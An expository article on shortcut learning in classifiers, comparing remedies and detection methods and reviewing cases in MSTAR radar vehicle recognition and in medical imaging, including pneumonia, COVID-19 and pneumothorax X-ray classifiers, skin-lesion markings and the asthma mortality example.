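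Holstege and colleagues' own method, whitening, needs no information about the confound. It applies to a simple classifier that combines features from an already trained network. Such a classifier tends to favour features that vary a lot, because a small weight on them is enough to move the score. Whitening rescales the features so that they all vary equally, and removes the correlations between them. In a simulation, the confound matched the label 90% of the time and was five times as large as the real feature. With whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than the 1,000 training examples, and still much better than without whitening when there were more. But whitening removes only the advantage of size, so a confound that predicts the label better than the object does, like brightness in the example with 95% and 90%, should still get more weight.

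### How well the remedies compare

The large gains on Waterbirds haven't carried over reliably to independent comparisons. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that careful ordinary training was hard to beat. Delzer and Bender cite this result and several later benchmarks, the most recent from 2024. They describe the findings as mixed, with ordinary training sometimes matching or exceeding the best specialised methods.

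Some of the difference comes from how Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings. They tuned every method on validation pictures in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, and they warn that developers would not normally have such a set. If the validation pictures had been as skewed as the training pictures, about 14 would have shown a waterbird on land. Misclassifying one more of these would have lowered that group's accuracy by about seven percentage points, which is more than the difference between group DRO and sampling the groups equally.

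Delzer and Bender therefore compared five methods under harsher conditions, with little data, a very strong confound, and validation pictures skewed the same way. The methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. However, the validation set had so few exceptions to the confound that choosing a model or its settings became unreliable.

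Their ranking needs independent confirmation, partly because Bender helped develop counterfactual knowledge distillation. The comparison may also have put group DRO at a disadvantage. Developers typically use group DRO from the start of training, but the comparison applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut, so that all the methods started from the same point.

### Finding shortcuts automatically

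If developers don't know the confound, they have to find it before they can use most of these remedies. One method, spectral relevance analysis, makes a heatmap for every picture showing which parts the classifier relied on, then sorts the heatmaps into clusters. Pictures classified by the sky would fall into a different cluster from pictures classified by the tanks. Delzer and Bender used this method to produce group labels and found that it had difficulty with complex features and with very small groups. The difficulty with small groups matters here because the exceptions to a strong confound form very small groups.

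Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested a method that describes shortcuts in words. They paired each of five kinds of sound with another that often accompanies it in real recordings, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the target sound always came with its companion, and another on clips without the companion. They tested the first classifier on both kinds of clip. Each score below is the mean of its accuracy on the target sound and its accuracy on everything else, so guessing would score 0.5.

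| Target and companion | Score with the companion | Score without it | What the method named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | No clock |

Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. The dog classifier had not, although every dog clip in its training data also contained a clock.

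To find the shortcuts, the software silenced short stretches of each clip, measured how the classifier's answer changed, and kept only the stretches that affected the answer most. Six audio-language models (programs that can describe recordings) captioned what was left. A language model then searched the captions for descriptions that recurred across 30 clips, and kept those that came from at least three of the six models. The resulting descriptions clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. The fourth, wind, got the less useful description "Continuous Sound", but someone who listened to the clips would probably recognise it.

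The method never listed a planted sound that a classifier had not learned to rely on, but it did produce some unexpected descriptions. For applause without laughter, it listed "Explosion", "Crowd Noise" and "Beep". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "Explosion" to the captioning programs misidentifying dense clapping. They treat the other two as possible shortcuts that they had not planted, because many of the applause clips contained crowds or music. They did not report testing whether the classifier relied on either sound. A developer who did not know which shortcuts had been planted would have to check such descriptions one by one.

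*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a text classifier uses a pattern in its training data. A language model first proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that can be run on any text. The software keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing their meaning, and the software measures whether the classifier becomes less confident in the label.

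The last step mattered because the models did not always use the patterns found in their training data. In one collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" tends to appear in pairs that people have labelled as contradictions. BERT, a widely used language model, relied on patterns like this, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs, did not. Of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The method also found patterns in film reviews that classifiers had to sort by sentiment, but the classifiers used none of them, and trying to correct for them did not help.

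In another test, a classifier had to sort online comments into toxic and harmless, and the method supplied the groups for last-layer retraining. Worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled groups. This suggests that automatic detection can sometimes replace the hand labelling that most of the remedies depend on.

But these confounds were already in the data, so there was no complete list of them to check the results against. The method recovered the biases that earlier researchers had found in the sentence pairs, but nobody knows how many others it missed. The training data of the language model that proposed the patterns may also have described the known biases, which would have made them easier to find than new ones.

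### Known, single and strong confounds

Experimenters who plant a confound know what to measure, and most of the remedies depend on that knowledge. A developer who balances tank photos across cloudy and sunny weather may still have a detector that relies on which camera took the photo, and its worst-group accuracy for weather would look excellent. Even when the confound is known, the training data may contain too few exceptions to it. If the emergency line's training calls included only five heart attacks without chest pain, it could retrain its model's last layer on a balanced set of only five calls from each group.

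Most of the experiments also involve a single planted confound with two possible values. Each additional two-valued confound doubles the number of groups. Sagawa and colleagues' test with lipstick and four irrelevant attributes had 64 groups, which was feasible with 162,770 photographs. Dividing the Waterbirds training set into 64 groups would leave an average of 75 pictures in each, and some groups could easily be empty. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists more complex shortcuts among the unsolved problems.

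Researchers also make the planted confound strong, because a weak one might produce no fault to study. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong. The 37-point difference between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends partly on the researchers' choice to match bird and background in 95% of the training images, and the dog classifier learned no shortcut from a clock that was present in every training example of a dog.

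## Recognising military vehicles in radar images with the vehicle removed

MSTAR is a collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, two of them tanks. A network trained on these images with the vehicle blanked out still identifies the right vehicle almost three-quarters of the time, so the rest of the image must contain clues to the vehicle type, though nobody put them there deliberately. This is the closest documented counterpart of the tank story, and other researchers can check it because the images are public.

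### How the collection tied vehicles to the ground

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from microwave echoes. An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies past a scene, and software combines the echoes from many points along the flight path into a sharper image than any antenna the aircraft could carry would produce on its own. The method works at night and through cloud, so the weather in the tank story would hardly matter. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulses couldn't reach. The ground around both returns a speckled echo, which radar engineers call clutter.

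Sandia National Laboratory collected the MSTAR images for the US military in the 1990s. They show T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck, a bulldozer and other vehicles. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, then identifies the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. The angle hardly changes and the surroundings are similar, so this is in effect a held-out test. Networks now score about 99% on it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR.

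The images of one vehicle type often share the same background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023). The backgrounds are all flat grassland, but *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the height, density and water content of the grass affect the echo, so a radar can distinguish two patches that look alike to a person. A plausible guess is that each vehicle stayed parked on its own patch while the aircraft circled, but the military hasn't published the details that would confirm this.

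### Warnings since 2004

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces the warnings back to two papers by R. Schumacher and colleagues from 2004 and 2005. They showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by exploiting ground that was identical in the training and test images, and warned against expecting such scores in real conditions. This work predates today's deep networks by years, so the problem isn't limited to them.

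In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on images of the ground alone and got over 40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In the same year, Heiligers and Huizing made heatmaps for a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on the ground to recognise six of the ten vehicles. Geng and colleagues changed the ground in the test images, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

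Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained a network on whole images and then blacked out parts of the test images. These are some of their results:

| | Nothing hidden | Vehicle hidden | Ground hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 97% | 0% | 17% |
| BTR-70 personnel carrier | 100% | 29% | 5% |
| ZIL truck | 97% | 97% | 34% |
| ZSU air-defence vehicle | 99% | 4% | 99% |
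| All ten vehicles | 98% | 27% | 33% |

Hiding the ground reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The network needed both the tank and its surroundings to recognise a T-72, but it recognised the ZSU from the vehicle alone. It also labelled 97% of the ZIL trucks correctly with the truck blacked out, although Belloni and colleagues suggest that "ZIL" may be its default label when its classification is uncertain.

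The network was not trained on images with blacked-out areas, so part of each drop in accuracy may come from the blacked-out area itself rather than from the loss of what it covers.

### Training without the vehicle

Shaya dealt with this problem by training a separate network on each kind of altered image, so that each network had already seen the holes in training. Each one started as ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shaya repeated the training three times for each kind of image, with different random seeds, and averaged the results.

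On whole MSTAR images, the network scored 99.1%. Shaya then blanked the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128-by-128 image, which left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Accuracy was still 73.3%. Blanking a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels gave 74.9%, hardly more. This matters because radar pulses can bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, so the nearest ground may carry real information about the vehicle's shape. If that were the main clue, accuracy should have dropped when the larger square covered more of this ground. (The shadow of a tall vehicle might still reach into the frame, and Shaya gives no figures on how often it does.)

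In the opposite test, the network saw only the central 64 by 64 pixels and scored 98.5%. So a network could learn to recognise these vehicles almost perfectly without the surrounding ground, but it could also get most of that score from the ground alone. This resembles the stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues arranged so that a network could classify them by either shape or position.

These figures show how much information each part of the image contains, but not which part a network uses when given the whole image, since the background-only network was given images without the vehicle.

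### Dividing the credit between vehicle, shadow and ground

Li and colleagues investigated which parts of an image networks use when they have been trained on whole images. They used the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that divides a joint result fairly among the players. Here the players are the vehicle, its shadow and the ground, and the result is the network's score for the right answer.

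Suppose there are only two regions, the vehicle and the ground. The score is 0 with both hidden, 4 with only the vehicle visible, 2 with only the ground visible, and 10 with both visible. If we reveal the ground first, it adds 2. If we reveal it after the vehicle, it adds 6. Its Shapley value is the average, 4. The vehicle adds 4 if revealed first and 8 if revealed second, so its value is 6. The two values add up to the full score of 10, so the ground gets 40% of the credit. With three regions there are six possible orders, and the Shapley value is the average over all six.

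Li and colleagues filled hidden regions with faint noise and applied the method to eight networks. The ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%. Four of the eight are below, with shares rounded to whole numbers:

| Network | Vehicle | Shadow | Ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 53% | 20% | 27% | 97.2% |
| MVGGNet | 33% | 33% | 34% | 95.8% |
| ResNet50 | 36% | 26% | 38% | 98.0% |
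| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27% | 23% | 50% | 98.2% |

In the four largest networks, the ground contributed more than the vehicle. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest test accuracy of the eight networks and also the largest contribution from the ground. The exact shares depend on what fills the hidden regions. The networks had not been trained on images filled this way, so the objection about blacked-out regions applies here too. The ranking of the networks is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

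Li and colleagues also tracked the shares for one network during training. The ground's share rose at first, before the network began to rely more on the vehicle. Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier also seems to have learned backgrounds before birds.

### Brightness, texture and the usual safeguards

Part of the clue is the ratio of a vehicle's average brightness to that of the ground around it. Li and colleagues found that this ratio varied between vehicle types in much the same way in the training and test images. To remove the clue, they rescaled the brightness of the ground in each image so that the ratio fell at random within the same narrow range for every vehicle. The share of each decision attributed to the ground fell, but the larger networks went on using it. Rescaling preserves the pattern of brighter and darker points, so these networks had presumably learned the texture of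 the grass as well.

Shaya's network had most of the safeguards that Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, expected to stop a modern network from making the tank mistake. It had trained on photographs first, the software adjusted the contrast of each image separately, and training used flipped and shifted copies. None of this changes the texture of the ground, and adjusting the contrast of a whole image has little effect on the difference between vehicle and ground within it.

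The safeguards did some good. Li and colleagues report that training on photographs first made ConvNeXt-Tiny rely less on the ground and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%. The ground's 50% share was measured after this training. Heatmaps exposed the fault in 2018, as Branwen would predict, but somebody had to make them and other people had to act on them.

Changing the network's design to fix the problem can also backfire. To suppress the ground, some researchers had added an attention module, a component that learns which parts of an image to emphasise. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that one such module made the ground stand out more in some MSTAR images. A likely reason is that the module learns from the same training metric as the rest of the network, and attending to the ground improves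 that metric. The paper's own network, HDANet, is also trained to mark where the vehicle is, so its training rewards separating the vehicle from the ground.

### A newer collection and a change of scene

ATRNet-STAR was meant to replace MSTAR. Liu and colleagues chose 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, and had a drone record them in a city, a factory, a woodland, a sandstone area and an area of bare soil. The collection has about 97,000 distinct images. (The published total of 194,324 counts each one twice, because it comes in two coordinate systems.)

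For the ordinary test, Liu and colleagues split the images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. In Shaya's tests, S is 80 pixels, the side of the square that hides or shows the vehicle:

| What the network sees | Ordinary test | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle square only | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | 5.2% | 5.2% |
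| Guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The last row before guessing is a control that MSTAR didn't need, because its vehicles sit at the centre of the image. ATRNet-STAR vehicles don't, so the blank square has to move with the vehicle. If trucks tended to be further left than cars, a network could learn this from the square's position, and the experimenter would wrongly credit the background. Shaya therefore trained a network on only a map of which pixels were blank. It scored 5.2%, so position helps a little, but far too little to explain 63.3%. The square is the same size in every image, so it doesn't reveal the vehicle's size.

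Knowing which of the five scenes an image shows would help very little either. All 40 types appear in three of the scenes, and 11 types appear in each of the other two. If the images in each scene were evenly divided among its vehicles, somebody who knew only the scene would guess the type correctly about 3% of the time. The network must have used finer differences within scenes. Liu and colleagues say they didn't move the vehicles often because of the time and cost, so many images probably show the same vehicle on the same spot. A random split would put images of that spot in both the training and test sets. Dietterich's students did much the same when they photographed insects one box at a time.

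The right-hand column gives the scores in new scenes. The networks were trained only on sandstone and bare soil, and Shaya tested them in the city, factory and woodland. The network that saw whole images scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but 22.8% in the new ones. The background-only network fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, barely better than the position control, so what it had learned applied only to the training scenes.

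Removing the background *raised* accuracy in all three new scenes, by 8 points overall, to 30.8%. The unfamiliar background had therefore been misleading the network. But the network had lost 74 points, so most of the fall must have other causes. Trees and buildings hide parts of the vehicles or mix their own echoes with the vehicles', and no mask can undo that. The 8 points may also understate the harm done by the background, because the mask doesn't remove all of it. A typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels on a side, so about two-thirds of the 80-pixel square that the mask keeps is still ground and shadow.

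The best network on the ordinary test is again not the best in new scenes. Of the ten networks Liu and colleagues compared, the one that scored highest on the ordinary test got 96.4% there and 19.5% in new scenes. HDANet scored only 89.1% on the ordinary test but was the best in new scenes, at 33.6%.

### A network that had already trained on radar images

SARATR-X performed best on that ordinary test. *SARATR-X* (2024) presents it as a foundation model for radar, a general network that others can adapt to their own tasks. The model was first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. One might hope that this would teach it what vehicles look like in radar, so that it would rely less on the ground around them.

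Shaya found no sign of this. SARATR-X and ConvNeXt had nearly the same accuracy on whole images in the ordinary tests, but with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, about 6 and 4 points higher than ConvNeXt. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on the vehicle square. Shaya suggests that a network learns a lot about the texture of terrain by filling in hidden parts of radar images, but hasn't tested this.

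Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. The results more directly support a weaker claim, that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it has nothing else to use. Removing the background in new scenes produced a gain of about 9 points for SARATR-X and 8 for ConvNeXt, a difference too small to show whether SARATR-X relies on it more. Shaya also used a single training recipe and enlarged the images to fit the network. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) describes a successor trained on 17 radar datasets with more varied scenes and sensors, which might help, but Shaya didn't test it.

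### Gaps in a library of vehicles

The viewing angle can become a confound too. A military recogniser would have example images of most vehicles from most angles, with some gaps. Shaya imitated this using ATRNet-STAR. In the hardest case, every vehicle had training images from 15 degrees, and 30 of the 40 also had some from 60 degrees. All the test images were from 60 degrees.

The network recognised 68.6% of the images of those 30 vehicles but only 9.0% of the images of the other ten. It had recognised 22.4% when none of the 40 had training images from 60 degrees, so adding images of the 30 made it worse at recognising the ten. It assigned 89.5% of the images of the ten to one of the 30, compared with 75% for random guessing. Apparently it had learned that an image from 60 degrees must show one of the vehicles it had seen from that angle, which was true throughout its training.

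In use, a system with this fault would misidentify a vehicle as another one it knows, while working well on most others. Shaya proposes a remedy that doesn't require a better network. Operators know the angle of each image, so software can compare it with the closest angle among the examples of each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

### A recipe for other image classifiers

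Several groups have found the MSTAR effect independently over two decades, and specialists were still using the flawed test twenty years after the first warning. The background-only results on ATRNet-STAR come only from a single-author preprint by Shaya, and the vehicles in that dataset are civilian. None of the networks is known to be in military use, so we can't infer from the results how the software of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, finds its targets.

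Shaya's controls cost a few extra training runs and work for any classifier whose developers know where the object is in each image:

1. Cover the object with a patch of the same size in every image, train on what is left, and compare the score with guessing.
2. Train on the patch that contains the object, with everything else blank.
3. If the object isn't always in the same place, train on the position of the patch alone, to find out how much the patch gives away.
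4. Test all of these networks, and the ordinary one, on images from places that supplied no training data.

A high score in the first test doesn't prove a fault. The network may not use the background when the object is in the image, and some backgrounds are informative everywhere. The clearest warning is that the network does better in new places when the background is hidden.

The first test would have been enough to expose the problem with the tank photographs. With a patch over every tank and a matching patch over part of every empty wood, a network could still have told the two sets apart perfectly by the sky. The second test could have been falsely reassuring, because a cloudy day dims the tank as well as the sky, and a network given only the area under the patch might still have sorted the photographs by brightness.

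## Medical image classifiers tested outside the hospitals that trained them

Shaya's tests only work for objects that fit under a patch, which rules out many diseases. Pneumonia, for example, can appear as a faint haze over much of a lung, with no clear edge. People who audit medical classifiers therefore rely more on testing them with images from hospitals that supplied no training data, or on altering one detail of an image to see whether the answer changes. The confounds they have found arose from hospital routine, such as which machine took the picture and what the doctors had already done for the patient.

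### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues wrote *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they knew of no earlier study that had tested whether a neural network for reading X-rays still worked at other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

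The researchers measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
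|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. They also scored lower in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but those differences could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

In the table, the network trained on both hospitals' images has an AUC of 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images, but 0.931 on the two sets combined. The combined AUC can exceed both of the others, as an average could not, because it also includes comparisons between images from different hospitals.

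### How disease rates turn into apparent skill

Those added comparisons are easy to get right by recognizing which hospital an image came from, without looking at the lungs. In this collection, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The mixed test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At those rates, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without it came from NIH.

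If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random, there is about a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image the higher score ranks these pairs correctly. In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and get the same score, which counts as half correct. Adding 73% to half of 25% gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861.

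A network can use the rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. When the researchers trained one to do so, it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

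This proves that the information is in the images but, like a background-only control, doesn't show whether the pneumonia network relied on it. To find out, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals, and trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
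|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network scored higher on the held-out test as the hospitals' pneumonia rates moved further apart. When the rates were equal, knowing which hospital an image came from didn't help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on the held-out test. Its Indiana scores fell as the rates moved apart, but this fall is much less certain than the rise in the held-out scores because Indiana had so few pneumonia cases.

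The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in the first table therefore doesn't mean that the network got worse when it left home. Its 0.815 was the best score any of the three networks achieved in Indiana, and slightly more than it managed on Mount Sinai images alone. The held-out score had been too high all along. A hospital that bought the network on the strength of that score would still be disappointed. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network raised false alarms for 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the mixed test, and for 77% of them in Indiana. (The second figure depends heavily on the few hardest of the 39 cases.)

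Besides shortcuts, differences in how hospitals labeled pneumonia and in how ill their patients were may also have made a network less accurate at a new hospital. Mount Sinai's labels counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to be taken to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients.

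Training a network only on a hospital's own images does not avoid the problem. Another of Zech and colleagues' networks correctly identified whether portable Mount Sinai X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia rates also differed between these departments, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

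Once researchers have identified such a confound, they can sometimes train a network to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) deals with whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The choice often reflects how ill the patient is, since someone who can't stand usually gets the front-to-back view. A network trained to ignore the view did better at outside hospitals than one trained normally.

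### COVID-19 detectors that read the margins

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these groups' training data closely resembled the data in the tank story. All the images of patients with COVID-19 came from one source and all the others from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly.

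To study the effect, they built networks the same way. Their 408 positive images came from a public collection of images taken from scientific papers and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. They also built a second dataset that looked safer because both kinds of image came from the region of Valencia in Spain. However, the negatives came from a single hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a different period.

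DeGrave and colleagues' networks had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. The AUC also dropped for simpler networks. It still dropped when the positive test images were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so the cause wasn't simply infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

Heatmaps of what the networks were using sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right, arrows left over from scientific papers, the edges of the image, and the outline of the heart. Because heatmaps are suggestive at best, the researchers also altered the images. In one example, they took the left-right marker from an image with COVID-19 and put it on an image without. The network's estimate of the odds that the patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to even. The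 opposite swap lowered the estimate for the positive image, but only to about 99%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, no more than four changed either estimate as much.

Even the lower scores on the other dataset may overstate how well the networks detect COVID-19. Patients with COVID-19 tended to be positioned differently from the others in both datasets, so a network could use this shortcut in both and keep some of its accuracy. An external test can therefore miss a shortcut if the two hospitals share the same habits. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is a judgement, because nobody knows how much of the remaining accuracy comes from positioning.

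The researchers trained their own copies of the published designs, so their results apply to a method of building detectors more than to any particular product. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, announced that *Nature Machine Intelligence* had published a later version of the work.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also shows how much the collection matters. It describes programs that each look for one kind of shortcut. The programs could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists had put together, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This rules out sharpness and contrast as shortcuts in those three collections, but checking for any other shortcut would require a separate program.

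A classifier can perform worse on newer images even when they come from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran until January 2022.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already found

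A shortcut can also carry over to another hospital and cause errors for particular patients at both. In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapsed lung.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's public chest X-rays to recognise 14 conditions. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and saw that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. He then checked every image of a collapsed lung in the test set for drains, and the researchers scored the network separately on images with and without them.

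| Images of pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Four in five of these images showed a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients. A pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if left untreated. The network did best on the patients with drains, who didn't need a detector because a doctor had already found the problem and put in a tube.

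A hypothetical network that catches 95% of collapsed lungs with drains and 50% of those without would catch 86% overall if 80% had drains. But patients who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung don't have a drain yet, so the network would miss half of them. Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that confounds like this reflect common medical practice and may exist everywhere. If other hospitals' archives also consist mainly of treated patients, an external test would give the same reassuring average.

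The comparison doesn't quite prove that the network relied on drains. Patients without one may have smaller collapses, which are harder to see and may not need draining. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also suspect that more reliable labels for the drained patients contributed. A more direct test would erase the drain from an image, or add one to an image of a healthy patient, and check whether the network's output changed. Whatever the cause, the network may miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who doesn't yet have a drain.

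The case combines a shortcut with a specification gap. More images of untreated patients would weaken the link between drains and the label, but the AUC would still give a missed untreated patient no more weight than a missed treated one.

Some weak subgroups involve no confound. The same researchers looked at a hip fracture network with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, of which the test set had 38. Subtle fractures are rare and hard to see, which is enough to explain the difference. The remedy is then more examples or sharper images, rather than a search for shortcuts.

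Finding such groups takes a specialist many hours, so the researchers tried to automate the search. Their software clustered test images that the network represented similarly, then compared the clusters' error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. The clusters were little help for a set of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands.

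### Ink and rulers on the skin

With skin cancer, the confound is less obviously a fault, because surgeons often draw on the skin next to a mole they intend to remove. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested whether this ink affects a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* recounts that the network rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when they had markings beside them. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly identifies, dropped significantly.

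Rulers can have a similar effect. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist who worked with Andre Esteva on a skin-cancer classifier at Stanford, has said that their program was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appeared more often in the training pictures of cancer.

If doctors mark the moles that worry them, a mark is evidence of melanoma. Suppose that 5% of the photographed moles are melanomas, and that doctors mark 80% of the melanomas and 10% of the harmless moles. A marked mole then has a 30% chance of being a melanoma, and an unmarked one about 1%. A program that ignored the mark would discard the opinion of someone who had examined the patient.

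But this works only where doctors mark moles in that way. At a clinic where a nurse marks every mole before photographing it, the ink is no sign of a doctor's suspicion, and the program would rate harmless moles as dangerous. A mole photographed at home has no doctor's mark, so the program may underestimate the danger. Even at the original clinic, doctors may count the same evidence twice. A doctor marks a suspicious mole, the program rates it as dangerous partly because of the mark, and the doctor then takes the rating as independent confirmation.

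So whether the ink is a fair signal or a shortcut depends on who takes the picture and what they do with the program's answer. Researchers can measure how much the program relies on the ink by changing it in a photograph. To find out whether that reliance does harm, they would need a trial comparing doctors who use the program with doctors who don't, counting the cancers missed and the harmless moles removed in each group.

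### The patients with asthma

This kind of failure can also occur in models trained on tables of patient records rather than images. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known medical example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which learned rules that people could read, inferred from the same records that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

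Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew that pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that followed the prediction that these patients were at low risk would have sent them home without the treatment that had kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, since it had presumably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

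This is a specification gap because the hospitals wanted to know how much danger a patient would be in without special care, but the label recorded whether the patient died after receiving the usual care. Records from another hospital would also have supported the rule about asthma if its doctors had been equally careful.

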